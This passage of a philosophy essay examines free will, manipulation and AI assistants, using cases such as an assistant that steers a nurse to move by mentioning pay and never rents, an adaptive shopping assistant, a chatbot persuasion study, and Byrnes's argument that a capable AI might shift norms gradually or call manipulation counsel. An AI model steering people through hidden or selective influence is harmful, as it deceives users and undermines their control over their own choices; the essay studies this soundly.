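Mele's character Paru raises the problem for libertarians about free will too, even though they deny that free choices are determined. Manipulators change her values as they changed Sally's, but her world is not deterministic. Until the last moment, it is undetermined whether she will choose to kill her neighbour Peter, choose to kill his twin Pecker, or fall unconscious. She kills Peter. Most people who excuse Sally will want to excuse Paru too, even though she could have done something else.

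If so, having real alternatives does not by itself make a manipulated person responsible. Libertarians need to say what else Paru lacks, and compatibilists may be able to give the same answer about Sally. Some philosophers conclude that the case is an equal problem for libertarians and compatibilists, and others that it supports the view that nobody is responsible for anything. But the problem may arise only when the manipulation happens in mid-life. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed attempt to write an indeterministic version of Ernie, and say it is hard to write one who meets the usual libertarian conditions and still seems not to be responsible.

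Paru's alternatives are also a poor selection, because they don't include deciding to leave both twins alone. Ana could have decided to stay at the hospital. If an assistant raises the chance that she will want to move from one in ten to nine in ten, a libertarian can say that she still had a free choice. But across a thousand nurses like her, about 800 more would want to move, and whoever set the odds could count on that increase without knowing what any one nurse would choose.

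### People who never had free will

Pereboom does not think chance would give us free will either. His position, hard incompatibilism, is that we lack the free will required for what he calls basic desert, whether or not determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains basic desert as deserving praise or blame just for having done the act while understanding its moral status, not because the praise or blame would do any good.

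Galen Strawson reaches a similar conclusion without any manipulators. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), he argues that people are responsible only if they chose how they are. They could not make that choice without already having some principles to choose by, and they would have to have chosen those principles too. Random events in the brain would not stop this regress, since people are not responsible for them.

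The argument depends heavily on the demand that people be the ultimate source of how they are. McKenna objects that this demand merely expresses what incompatibilists already believe, and so can't persuade anyone else. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense supports the demand in some places and contradicts it in others. Strawson also has a very strong kind of responsibility in mind, one that would make sense of the idea that eternal torment in hell could be a just punishment. He agrees in *The Bounds of Freedom* that people can be fully responsible, in an ordinary compatibilist sense, for what they do.

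If Strawson is right, no AI can take ultimate responsibility away from anyone, because nobody has it. Ana would not have been the ultimate source of her wish to move even if she had spent those two years talking to no one. But sceptics about free will generally think that people can be responsible in other ways, which steering can damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three of these ways. An act can be attributable to a person because it reflects who they are. A person can be answerable for an act, which means others may fairly ask for their reasons and invite them to reconsider. And people can take charge of something, such as a conference or their own lives. Bruce Waller says we deeply value and enjoy taking charge, even though nobody deserves blame.

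The murder Sally committed after psychologists changed her is a poor reflection of the person her friends had known. Tomas lost charge of his life when the AI guardian took it over, whether or not determinism is true. Selective advice interferes with Ana's answerability. If her colleagues ask why she is leaving, she will honestly tell them about the pay, but she can't explain how she weighed the rents, because the assistant made sure she never did. Caruso (2014) notes that Pereboom also thinks people can deliberate rationally while believing that causes beyond their control determine what they do. So a sceptic about free will can object as strongly as anyone else to an assistant that spoils someone's deliberation.

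A sceptic about free will can't say that the people who built the assistant deserve to suffer for its steering. Pereboom would base our response to wrongdoers on protecting those at risk, on reconciliation and on the wrongdoer's moral improvement. This approach changes less for AI steering than for murder, because when steering is a learned strategy that no one at the company intended, it may be hard to find anybody who deserves much blame on any theory. The useful response in that case is to retrain the system and warn its users.

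## Whether the person or the machine is the main cause of a choice

Ana decided to move after her AI assistant had spent two years encouraging her to. We can ask whether she or the assistant did more to cause the move without settling who deserves praise or blame for it. Some compatibilists think the answer helps to show whether she acted freely, and they use this idea in a soft-line reply to the manipulation argument.

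### Causes and interventions

Interventionism is the view that X causes Y if setting X directly, while leaving its usual causes and everything else alone, would change Y. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down would not bring on a storm, so the barometer does not cause the storm. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, credit the view mainly to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. Interventionism works equally well in a deterministic world, because we can ask what would have followed from a different decision even if the past made the actual one inevitable.

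By this test, Ana's decision caused her move, and so did her grandparents' chance meeting. The assistant's selective advice was also a cause if hearing about the rents would have made her stay. To find a main cause, we have to compare how strong these causal links are.

A causal link can be strong in two ways, which Tierney and Glick call reliability and stability. Reliability is how well the link holds when we change the cause. If a world-class darts player picks a different target, the dart lands somewhere different, and we can predict where from her choice, but we can predict very little from a beginner's choice. Stability is how well the link holds when we change the circumstances. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* borrows an example from Marius Usher in which one person dies from a shot to the heart and another from a shot to the leg, with no doctor near either.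 A doctor could easily have saved the second person, so the link between that shot and the death is less stable.

### Danny, Manny and Diana

In 2017 the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias used these two measures to define the causal source of an event, which is the cause with the strongest link to it. On their definition, the link from X to Y is stronger than the link from W to Y if and only if it meets two conditions:

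1. Reliability: with the background conditions fixed, the first link correctly predicts Y for a wider range of the settings we could give X than the second does for the settings we could give W.
2. Stability: when the background conditions change, the first link goes on predicting Y through a wider range of relevant changes than the second.

They add that people are free and responsible with respect to an act only if its causal source lies in their own decision-making. (Sometimes they say only that people are less responsible when it lies elsewhere.)

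Danny, who lives in a deterministic world, finds a wallet with $500 in it on a deserted street. He sees good reasons both for keeping the money and for returning it, thinks it over, and keeps it. Manny lives exactly the same life, but the goddess Diana assembled his zygote thirty years before the theft so that he would keep the money. His case is the same as Ernie's. Each man's decision caused his theft, because if either had decided differently, the money would have stayed in the wallet.

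In a changed scenario, Danny has just decided to keep the money when his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he wanders off without it. If only Manny's decision were at work, the same text would distract him too. But Diana would have foreseen the text and built his zygote differently. *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, by Torek, gives a version in which she would have arranged for her man to turn his phone off earlier in the day. Her plan therefore leads to the theft in circumstances where Manny's decision alone would not, which makes her the source of the theft.

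Danny has no manipulator like Diana. The state of the world thirty years earlier also determined what he did, but a small change in other conditions would have led to a different result, so his own decision is the most stable cause of his theft. If this is right, manipulation differs from determinism in a way that matters to freedom, and the manipulation argument fails.

### Ten evenings

Nadia buys a pair of headphones one evening after seeing an advertisement for them. To find out which cause was stronger, we can hold each one fixed in turn and vary the other circumstances of the evening. We assume that she would never buy the headphones without the cause we are testing. The table uses invented numbers to show on how many evenings she buys them.

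| Circumstances | One advertisement | Her own decision to buy | An AI that watches and adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes; it rains; she is on her phone instead of her laptop | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| She is tired; a friend rings; a large bill arrives; a rival brand is cheaper; she sees a bad review; the shop's website is down for an hour | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Her bank blocks her card | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
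| All ten evenings | 3 | 9 | 10 |

The advertisement leads to a purchase only when nothing interferes. Once Nadia has decided to buy, she rings her friend back later or tries the website again, and only the blocked card stops her. Her decision leads to a purchase on nine evenings and the advertisement on three, so judged by stability, she is the source of the purchase.

In another version of the case, the advertisement is replaced by a shopping assistant that a retailer has set to sell Nadia these headphones. If a bill arrives, the assistant offers to spread the cost; if she sees the bad review, it shows her a good one; and if the bank blocks her card, it suggests another way to pay. The assistant leads to the purchase on all ten evenings and her decision does so on nine, so the assistant is the source when judged by stability. Nadia buys the same headphones as she did after the advertisement,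 and may feel just as sure that she wanted them.

The result depends on a single evening and on which evenings we include. If we add three evenings on which the assistant is offline and nothing else goes wrong, Nadia's decision succeeds on 12 evenings out of 13 and the assistant on 10, which makes her the source again. Deery and Nahmias count only "relevant" changes in the background, but Nadia and the retailer could easily disagree about which changes those are.

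### Steering that adapts

The assistant beats Nadia on stability, even if it is no more persuasive than the advertisement at any given moment, because it detects what has gone wrong and tries something else. William James contrasted Romeo with iron filings. Filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in between, but Romeo will find a way round a wall to reach Juliet. People are usually the main causes of what they do because they find ways round obstacles, as Romeo does, and most influences on them don't. A billboard, a film or a single speech may change someone's life, but it can't respond if something distracts them. Adaptive steering therefore threatens a person's place as the source of their acts in a way that fixed influence, however strong, normally does not.

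Other philosophers also connect control with correction. Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, compares control to the way a driver who means to turn right steers around whatever is in the road. He holds that the responsible agent is the earliest source of such robust causation. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses the view of Gideon Yaffe, who imagines two people who grow up shut in dark rooms and become docile subjects of a monarch. One is there by misfortune, while the other has a jailer who wants him docile and would correct him if he became less so. Yaffe thinks the jailer's prisoner is less free, because fewer lives are open to him.

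We could test an AI for this kind of persistence. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, treat adaptation as the most important mark of a goal-directed agent. In their example, Mr Jones waters his lawn because it makes the grass green. If someone replaced the grass with a type that needs less water, he might water it less. An experimenter can therefore change the effects of an agent's actions and see which result the agent still tries to reach.

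Suppose we try this on Ana's assistant by cutting the salary in the other city. Under open advice, the assistant reports the cut, and she may well decide to stay. Under selective advice, it stops mentioning money and starts mentioning the beaches, and she still wants to go. Her move depends on the facts and her values under open advice, but on the assistant's aim under selective advice. A test that looked only at how well Ana reasons could not tell these cases apart. But if the selective assistant only recited a fixed list of facts about pay, it would be more like the advertisement, and Ana would probably still be the source of her move.

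A shopping experiment gives some idea of how far present AI systems can steer people's choices. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a study in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing blindly would have taken a sponsored one about 20% of the time. With a search engine that moved sponsored books up the list, 22.4% took one. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% took a sponsored book.

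Fewer than a quarter of the people the chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias. Another group got a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books, but 55.5% of that group still chose one of those books.

This is good evidence that conversation can redirect purchases far better than a place at the top of a list. We can't tell how much of the effect came from adapting to each customer, because no group read a fixed sales pitch. The chatbot also had far less control over the outcome than Diana. It only had to get customers to choose any sponsored book, and it still failed nearly four times in ten.

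### The boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick object that the more reliable source of an action may not be the more stable one. A mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and the assassin decides to poison the enemy's dinner on a Thursday. Her decision is the more reliable cause because she could have chosen another method or day and the murder would still have followed, whereas the boss could choose only whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision is the more stable cause. An assassin killing for fun might stay at home if it rained or she caught a cold. An assassin under contract would go out anyway, and if she failed, the boss could hire another.

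Deery and Nahmias do not say how to weigh one measure against the other, and Tierney and Glick find a problem with every way of fixing this. If a cause must rank highest on both measures to be the source of an event, neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible, though either would have been if they had acted alone. If ranking highest on one measure is enough, both are responsible, which seems right. But Manny's decision is as reliable a cause of his theft as Diana's plan is, so he also becomes a source, and there is no longer a relevant difference between him and Danny.

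We would have to excuse the boss if we gave priority to reliability, and the assassin if we gave it to stability. Putting stability first also causes problems in ordinary accidents. A driver who isn't paying attention hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might have caused a crash in more kinds of weather and traffic than his inattention would, but he is surely still to blame.

Sourcehood could instead come in degrees. The boss might then be more of a source than the assassin, which sounds plausible. But Manny's and Danny's decisions are equally strongly linked to their thefts, so the two men would be sources to the same degree, and the reply to the manipulation argument would fail again.

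The same conflict arises in the case of Nadia and the shopping assistant. Nadia can choose what colour of headphones to buy, how many pairs and when, and the purchase follows her choice each time. The retailer has set the assistant only to sell her the headphones. Her decision is therefore the more reliable cause and the assistant the more stable one, and neither is the source on the original definition. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* finds the same problem in Sally's story, since the psychologists want her neighbour dead but leave the time and the means to her.

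One possible solution is to count the boss's order among the assassin's own reasons. She would then go out in the rain too, and would score higher on both measures. Similarly, if we left the assistant running when we tested Nadia's decision, it would help her get around the blocked card, and she would match it on stability and beat it on reliability. But this approach makes the assassin the only source of the murder and excuses the boss. Tierney and Glick also suspect that it is circular, because we would be using a theory of free will to build the causal model that we meant to use to determine who is free.

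A more capable AI could resolve the conflict in its own favour. MacDermott and colleagues use "retargetability" to mean how well an agent adapts when its goal changes. If the assistant could bring about any choice of product, colour and day that the retailer picked, it would match Nadia on reliability and still beat her on stability. General-purpose assistants are closer to this than advertisements are, because their operators can give them new aims in a sentence.

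The objection mainly weakens the idea that a causal measure can tell us whom to blame. Tierney and Glick accept that such measures can show where to intervene. Filling in the pothole may be the best way to prevent crashes even if the driver is at fault. Similarly, if an assistant gets around every obstacle on Nadia's side, changing the assistant will protect her better than warning her, whoever is responsible for the purchase.

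### Ties and lucky manipulators

On Deery and Nahmias's account, if Diana's plan and Manny's decision had equally strong links to the theft, both would be causal sources of it, and Diana and Manny might share responsibility equally. For this reason, Torek objects to talk of "the" causal source. So an AI can become a main cause of what someone does while that person remains a main cause too.

The account also requires a manipulator who can ensure the result. If Diana could only hope for the theft, Deery and Nahmias would take the hard line and hold Manny responsible. This has odd consequences in a case from *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, where a trainee neurosurgeon tries to turn a gentle woman called Nelida into a killer and succeeds by pure luck. Most of his later patients die, and the others develop unrelated obsessions. The link between his decision and the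 murder Nelida commits is therefore very unstable, so she counts as the source of the murder, even though she has lost her old values as completely as Sally did.

In another of the paper's cases, Mac is driving to his next target with a machine that changes people's values. His truck hits a rumble strip, a coffee cup falls on the machine's button, and the signal happens to reach Claudia, a woman on a passing bus. Claudia goes through exactly the same thing whether or not she was Mac's target. If she was, his plan is the source of what she does next, because he would have tried again had the signal missed. If he was on his way to someone else, she is the source.

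Applied to AI, the account covers influence that comes from an operator's aim or a learned strategy, but usually not side effects. If a music app dulls a listener's taste by accident, it would not have changed its recommendations to dull her taste had it survived. On this account, she is therefore still the source of what she plays, even if she has lost as much as someone whose app did it on purpose. Because sourcehood concerns whether something else controls the result, we need other tests to decide whether a preference is still her own.

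### How much an AI would have to foresee

Diana's success depends on predicting thirty years of Manny's life. In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that nobody in a universe like ours could make such a prediction, even if determinism is true. For example, someone could set up 5,000 dominoes so that the last one falls after 500 seconds and lights a New Year sign at midnight. But if a flare leaves the sun as they push the first domino, its radiation could arrive about 500 seconds later and knock out the switch just before the sign lights. They could not have known about the flare when they pushed the domino, because no information travels faster than light.

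The same limit applies to Diana. If aliens thirty light years away send us a message as she makes the zygote, it will reach Earth just when Manny is due to find the wallet, and he may be at home watching the news instead. Torek adds that tiny differences can grow into large ones, as they do in the weather, so she would need a microscopically detailed description of everything within thirty light years to guarantee the theft. Deery and Nahmias conclude that we can learn nothing about determinism in our world from the manipulation argument, which relies on such a manipulator.

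Critics reply that requiring perfect prediction sets "too high a bar". People carry out long-term plans without it, and they can manipulate each other without knowing exactly what the victim will do. This seems right about manipulation in general, but a manipulator who often fails has a less stable link to the result, so the reply doesn't show that Diana is the source of the choice.

Deery and Nahmias themselves point to a kind of control that the speed of light does not rule out. People can predict near-future events fairly well, especially those they control in real time by adjusting what they do. A manipulator who stays to watch and correct needs much less foresight than one who acts once and leaves. In an invented example, a planner has to foresee ten turning points in someone's life and has a 90% chance of being right about each, so the whole plan works only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).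 A clumsy persuader whose attempts succeed only 30% of the time, but who can watch the result and try up to ten times, succeeds at least once about 97% of the time.

This assumes that each attempt is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened before. A person with a firm reason to refuse might refuse all ten times, and repeated attempts give her more chances to notice the steering. Still, repeated attempts can evidently make up for much weaker prediction.

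Deery and Nahmias say this kind of control is more like fatalism than determinism, because the result will come about whatever else happens. An AI that kept correcting its approach would make fatalism true on a very small scale. Nadia would end up with the headphones whether or not it rained, her friend rang or the bank blocked her card.

How much foresight an AI needs to count as the source also depends on the person, because the AI has to succeed in more circumstances than her own decision would. Nadia carries out her decision on nine evenings in ten, which is hard to beat, but an AI that managed six could replace someone who managed only five. This means forgetful people are less often the sources of their acts, which may seem unfair, but Deery and Nahmias accept something similar. They suggest that if the noise of a lawnmower is a better predictor than people's own thinking of whether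 they stop to help a stranger, those who walk past may be less responsible.

Ana's assistant talks to her most days, so it only has to predict how she will feel by the end of the week. The tutor in the upbringing case would have needed something like Diana's powers to choose the job Ana would want at thirty when she was only five. The tutor shaped more of her than the assistant did, but it is a much less likely source of this particular wish. A tutor that stayed on as her assistant for the next twenty-five years would not need those powers.

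## Whether advice can be told apart from manipulation

An AI that watches someone and adjusts its approach has more control over them than one that speaks once, but good teachers also watch and adjust. If a pupil doesn't follow one explanation of fractions, the teacher tries another. So adjusting to a person's responses can't be the whole difference between advice and manipulation, and anyone who writes rules for AI assistants needs another way to tell them apart.

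Philosophers debating free will usually discuss drastic manipulation, as when psychologists replace Sally's values overnight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls this global manipulation and contrasts it with ordinary manipulation, such as nagging, guilt trips and exaggeration. Ana's assistant uses only ordinary methods, and philosophers disagree about what makes those manipulative.

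### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions, which works because the person is unaware of it. Persuasion appeals openly to someone's capacity to decide, and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but in both cases they know they are being influenced.

In one of their examples, a martini lover plans an evening of drinking despite agreeing that it is a bad idea. Friends who know the martini lover worries about gaining weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where the martini lover will see them, and the tactic works. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, and most people who discovered it would probably feel a little tricked. Their definition explains how someone can be manipulated with accurate information and for their own good.

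Defining manipulation as hidden influence works less well when the influence is open. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim, yet people commonly call nagging manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that if we cannot resist open pressure, it is coercion, and if we can but don't, we have simply acted on bad reasons. Neither description seems to fit a parent who gives in after three months of nagging.

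Cass Sunstein objects that it is hard to say how much an influencer must reveal, such as whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues answer that influence isn't hidden as long as people's usual assumptions hold. Smokers assume that health officials want to put them off smoking. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the pictures to get smokers to drink instead, the influence would be hidden.

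Selective advice is hidden in this sense, because Ana assumes that her assistant has no stake in where she lives. If it had told her that an employer was paying it to recruit her, its constant talk of pay would be closer to an ordinary sales pitch. But disclosure may protect people less than this suggests. In the e-book experiment described earlier, more than half of the customers chose a sponsored book despite a warning and a label.

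Susser and colleagues' definition also requires that somebody intends the influence to be hidden. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that it is controversial whether language models have intentions. It is therefore unclear whether the definition covers a strategy that the assistant learned in training but nobody at the company wanted.

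### Influence that bypasses or subverts reasoning

Subliminal advertisements, such as flashes of ice cream on a cinema screen, would clearly be manipulative if they made people buy things without thinking, and a natural explanation is that they would bypass reasoning. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the real power of such messages is almost certainly much exaggerated.) But people who are guilt-tripped or told an exaggeration are still thinking, so a strict bypassing definition excludes most of what we normally call manipulation. A looser definition that covers every non-rational influence is too broad, because it includes dressing smartly for a job interview.

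Massimo Renzo's version avoids both problems. He thinks manipulators deliberately exploit their target's reasoning so that the target fails to respond properly to the reasons they have.

Selective advice doesn't bypass Ana's reasoning, so it isn't manipulation under the strict definition. Renzo's definition fits it much better, because the assistant relies on her to reason sensibly about the facts it has picked. But it is hard to say which reasons count. Suppose the move would be good for Ana even with the higher rents. The assistant has then led her to the right choice. Renzo allows that people can be manipulated into doing the right thing for the wrong reason, but better pay is a perfectly good reason to move, and Ana's reasons are only incomplete, as everyone's are to some extent.

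### Trickery

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, such as truth for beliefs and suiting the situation for emotions. Shakespeare's Iago, who convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful, fits this description. The martini lover's friends do not, because their articles moved that person closer to the ideals.

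Nagging was a problem for this account too, since a nagged parent can give in without believing anything false. In 2025 Noggle broadened the account to say that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including the mistake of acting against one's better judgement. This would cover the parent, and also Ana in the pressure case if she gave in to a wish she thought unwise.

The assistant's selective advice gives Ana only true beliefs about pay, but Noggle's ideals also apply to attention, which should go to what is most relevant. The assistant distorts her attention by mentioning the pay so often and never the rents, so its advice is trickery. Philosophers disagree about whose standards matter. Suppose the assistant's makers sincerely think rents are trivial. In Noggle's original version, manipulators must aim at something they themselves regard as faulty, so the makers are not manipulating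 Ana. Jason Hanna uses an objective standard, under which they may be manipulating her.

### Indifference to reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk accepts that the account of manipulation as trickery explains many standard cases, but thinks it fails in the most important ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines manipulation as influencing someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons for them to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants, so a manipulator need not wish to mislead anyone.

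This definition fits software that companies train to get results. A sales system that learns to say whatever leads to a purchase may use a sound argument one day and flattery the next, without distinguishing between them. But the definition seems too broad when applied to a doctor who truthfully tells her patients that smoking is damaging their lungs, but only because she has found that saying so makes them stop. She has given them an excellent reason, so it would be odd to say that she manipulated them.

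Like the doctor, Ana's assistant gave a real reason, since better pay is a reason to move. But it chose to mention the pay for its effect on her, and would have mentioned the beaches instead if the salary had fallen. Klenk counts this kind of selective advice as manipulation, even if nobody at the company planned it. On this view, whether Ana has been manipulated depends on how the assistant chose its words, which she can't learn from any single message.

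Three of these four approaches can classify selective advice as manipulation, but strict bypassing does not. None of the four includes a threshold for how much selection is too much, though every adviser has to leave something out. Even a nutrition label that lists calories and not flavour may lead shoppers to think more about health than taste. Jones and Bergen suggest there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion when people select facts to support a case.

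### Byrnes's argument

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, published on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2026, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, argues that the distinction between good advice and manipulation is hard to define because people base it on a false picture of the self. (An ontology is a view of what kinds of things exist.)

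The picture starts with our habit of treating our feelings as properties of things. For instance, we feel disgust at a nappy and think the disgustingness is in the nappy. Byrnes thinks we do the same with surprise. When an animal or person keeps surprising us, we come to see unpredictability as part of its nature. If the surprising behaviour reliably leads to the same result, we say the creature wants that result. Someone watching a man drink coffee can't predict exactly how his hand will move, but can predict that the cup will reach his mouth. In this picture, the wanting starts in him and has no earlier cause.

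We picture ourselves in the same way, each with an inner self that wants and acts without anything causing it to. Any explanation of our wants by earlier causes then feels like a threat to our freedom, and the better it predicts what we do, the more threatening it feels. Someone who learns that an empty stomach releases a hormone that makes people hungry may feel slightly controlled by that hormone.

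Byrnes uses this to explain what we mean by manipulation. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, tracing the causes back seems to lead to Bob's will rather than Ahmed's, so we think of Ahmed as Bob's instrument. For the same reason, we hold someone responsible for a robbery if they brainwashed the robber into wanting to commit it.

But every real self has causes of its own. People's deepest wants depend on their biology, their circumstances and what others have said to them, so tracing a want back to its source has no natural stopping point. Byrnes adds that the better we can model someone, the less sense it makes to say that they are expressing their own agency. People stacking rocks don't wonder whether they are letting the rocks be themselves, and a very capable AI might come to see people in much the same way, as systems that respond predictably to what it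 does.

Byrnes argues that an AI with an excellent model of people would plan with that model and stop using the false picture of people that the concept of manipulation belongs to. One objection is that a false picture may be harmless, since a NASA engineer can plan a flight to the moon despite the impression that it follows us as we walk at night. Byrnes replies that the engineer succeeds by ignoring that impression and using physics.

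His conclusion is more cautious than his argument. His "current guess" is that manipulation has no exact definition, or at least none that would help make AI safe. He also reviews the technical proposals he knows of and finds that none solves his problem.

### Approval and disapproval

Byrnes also thinks that "counsel" and "manipulation" partly express how we feel about an influence. People who become skilled at changing others' desires tend to call it inspiration or leadership. He notes that the title of a famous self-help book, *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, uses "influence" rather than "manipulate". An AI that wanted to avoid manipulation might likewise call whatever it was doing helpful counsel.

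*Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) describes an app called Breakthrough, which helps users question social expectations and decide for themselves how to live. Cordula uses it eagerly, drops several old friends because those friendships now seem merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon. She is content and can give her reasons. Klenk and Hancock think she seems manipulated even though she is autonomous, and conclude that people can be manipulated without losing their autonomy. But she may seem manipulated to readers just because they dislike what she did to her friends. If the app had led her to ring her mother every Sunday, fewer readers would probably feel that it had too much power over her.

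Still, a word can express disapproval and also describe something real. Two people who disagree about whether to call Ana's assistant manipulative can agree that it kept mentioning the pay and never the rents, and that it did so to get her to move. Anne Barnhill recommends something like this for applied ethics: identifying the feature of an influence that led someone to call it manipulative, then asking whether that sort of influence is a problem.

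### Manipulation without an uncaused self

Byrnes may be right about the way many people picture themselves, a claim he limits mostly to mainstream Western culture and supports with everyday examples. But a concept can still be useful after the picture it came from turns out to be false. People once thought the sun moved around the earth each day, and we can still say exactly when it will rise. Byrnes accepts that many everyday ideas about physics correspond roughly to something in real physics, but says he has looked for a similar replacement for the concept of manipulation and hasn't found one.

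Compatibilists offer several tests for telling advice from manipulation, since they never assumed that people are uncaused. Susser and colleagues call the person free of all influence a fiction, and think that even autonomous people are only partly the authors of their lives. Their test is whether the influence is hidden from its target, which doesn't depend on where the chain of causes began. The test would still apply if an AI had a better model of Ana, because an AI that knew exactly what she assumed about it would also know exactly when it was taking advantage of a false assumption.

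Deery and Nahmias's idea of a causal source preserves part of the tracing that Byrnes describes. If Bob would have found another way to get the button pressed had Ahmed doubted the lie, Bob's plan is a more stable cause of the pressing than Ahmed's decision. This can be true even if neither man has an uncaused will. Here, too, better modelling can make a charge of manipulation more apt, because an AI that predicts Ana well can more reliably ensure that she moves whatever happens.

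One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a similar test, based on whether we can predict how a conversation will end without knowing who the listener is. If an AI wants everybody to favour a future full of pink ponies, we can predict where its conversations will end, even if the listener hates horses. To predict the result of honest counsel, we need to know what the listener is like. The test separates open advice from selective advice, but a good maths teacher is an obvious exception, as the commenter partly recognises, because the teacher also wants every pupil to reach the same answer. Byrnes thinks that an AI can't explain a difficult new idea well unless it cares whether people end up understanding it.

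Prediction creates a difficulty for advisers, because an AI that can foresee the effect of every sentence knowingly brings about the result whatever it says to Ana. Defenders of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to improve decisions) similarly argue that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so putting the salad there on purpose is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded underground train but still may not shove out a rival for the same job just as the doors close. Similarly, an AI that can't avoid influencing Ana can still choose what to tell her based on what is true and relevant to her question, even if it foresees what she will do.

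The compatibilist replies are weaker when the influence changes preferences. Another commenter describes deception without mentioning free will, as one party saying false or partly true things that predictably mislead a second party, who then does what the first wanted. This fits selective advice well, but it takes the second party's preferences as fixed, and Byrnes is mainly worried that people's goals are unsettled and open to change. In the upbringing case, the tutor need not have told Ana anything false. To say whether it wronged her, we need an account of what makes a preference her own, and the available accounts disagree most about that case.

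### Whether the concept has to be exact

Some philosophers have stopped looking for an exact definition. Felicia Ackerman argues that manipulation is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, playing on impulses and other features, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen thinks an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles clear examples of manipulation, and that the concept rests on a metaphor of operating a person like a machine. Sunstein, who proposes a legal right not to be manipulated, thinks an approximate definition that picks out the worst forms is enough.

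This is a good answer if the question is whether people can use the concept. Courts and friends apply vague words every day, and a company that trained an assistant to hide the rents from Ana could not defend itself by pointing to borderline cases.

Byrnes needs more than an approximate definition of manipulation because he wants to build the concept into an AI's motives. He imagines a system that respects social norms but also aims to maximise pleasure. It might shift the norms a little at a time, with each step looking like acceptable advice, until people approved of a future that would horrify them now. An approximate definition leaves gaps, and a capable system with a reason to look for them will probably find some.

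Several commenters think human judgement could close the gaps. We could tell an AI not to influence us in ways we would call manipulation, and to ask about doubtful cases. One argues that if an honest AI following this instruction persuades us to want pink ponies, we probably liked ponies all along. Another replies that the AI has been talking to the person who gives the final approval. Someone who judged the whole plan from outside, before the conversations began, might call it severe manipulation. Tests of endorsement have the same weakness when the steering is long and thorough. The objection suggests that the judges should include people the AI has not been advising, although they would be hard to find if everyone used the same few assistants.

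### A mind made of parts

In a comment on Byrnes's post, the researcher John Wentworth gives a reason to expect an exact concept after all. He starts from the idea that general intelligence works by dividing problems into smaller ones. A mind might consist of many copies of a general problem-solver, each of which can set goals for others. One copy could often reach its own goal faster by overwriting another's, so that both worked on the same goal. But if the copies did this all the time, the mind could not carry out any complicated plan, so a capable mind of this kind must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth guesses that different minds would tend to arrive at the same natural solution, though he concedes that his argument doesn't describe it.

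Byrnes replies with the example of a wet wool sweater that he wants to wear in ten minutes. Only the dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time, but that would shrink it, and he wants to look nice. If a part of his mind had drying the sweater as its only goal, it might remove this obstacle by deleting the goal of looking nice. Byrnes thinks this doesn't happen because human minds don't have such separate parts, and we keep our other goals in mind while we work on a small problem.

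Wentworth answers that the drying part would gain nothing by deleting the other goal. It would instead try to take over more of the mind's attention, and this does happen. People often become absorbed in a small task and forget why they started it. Another commenter points out that the puzzle remains even if the mind handles one goal at a time. A man who needs to buy food might tie a string round his finger to remind his later self, but he doesn't consider making himself vomit so that his later self will be hungrier and more likely to go to the shop.

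Wentworth's argument weakens Byrnes's case. Nobody thinks that a part of a planning system has an uncaused will, yet giving it information seems really different from corrupting its goal. If so, the distinction doesn't depend on the false picture of the self, even if our ordinary way of drawing it does.

It is less clear that the solution would help Ana. A mind might protect its parts by limiting what they can do. One commenter imagines a route planner that can choose "turn left at the light" but can't change what the rest of the mind wants. An assistant that talks to people can't work under that limit, because any true sentence might change what someone wants. An AI could also protect its own parts without giving people the same protection. And the parts of a mind get their goals from the larger plan they serve, which provides a standard for judging whether one has been corrupted, but nobody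 assigned Ana her goals, and she is still working some of them out, partly by talking to the assistant.

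## Whether a person still steers their life when a stronger agent helps

An AI could reduce Ana's control over her life without changing what she wants. Suppose it only makes sure that she gets what she already wants. Tomas lost his self-determination because his guardian's decisions did not depend on his wishes. Ana's helper would act on her wishes, so it is less obvious whether she would still be deciding how her future goes.

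### The last $250

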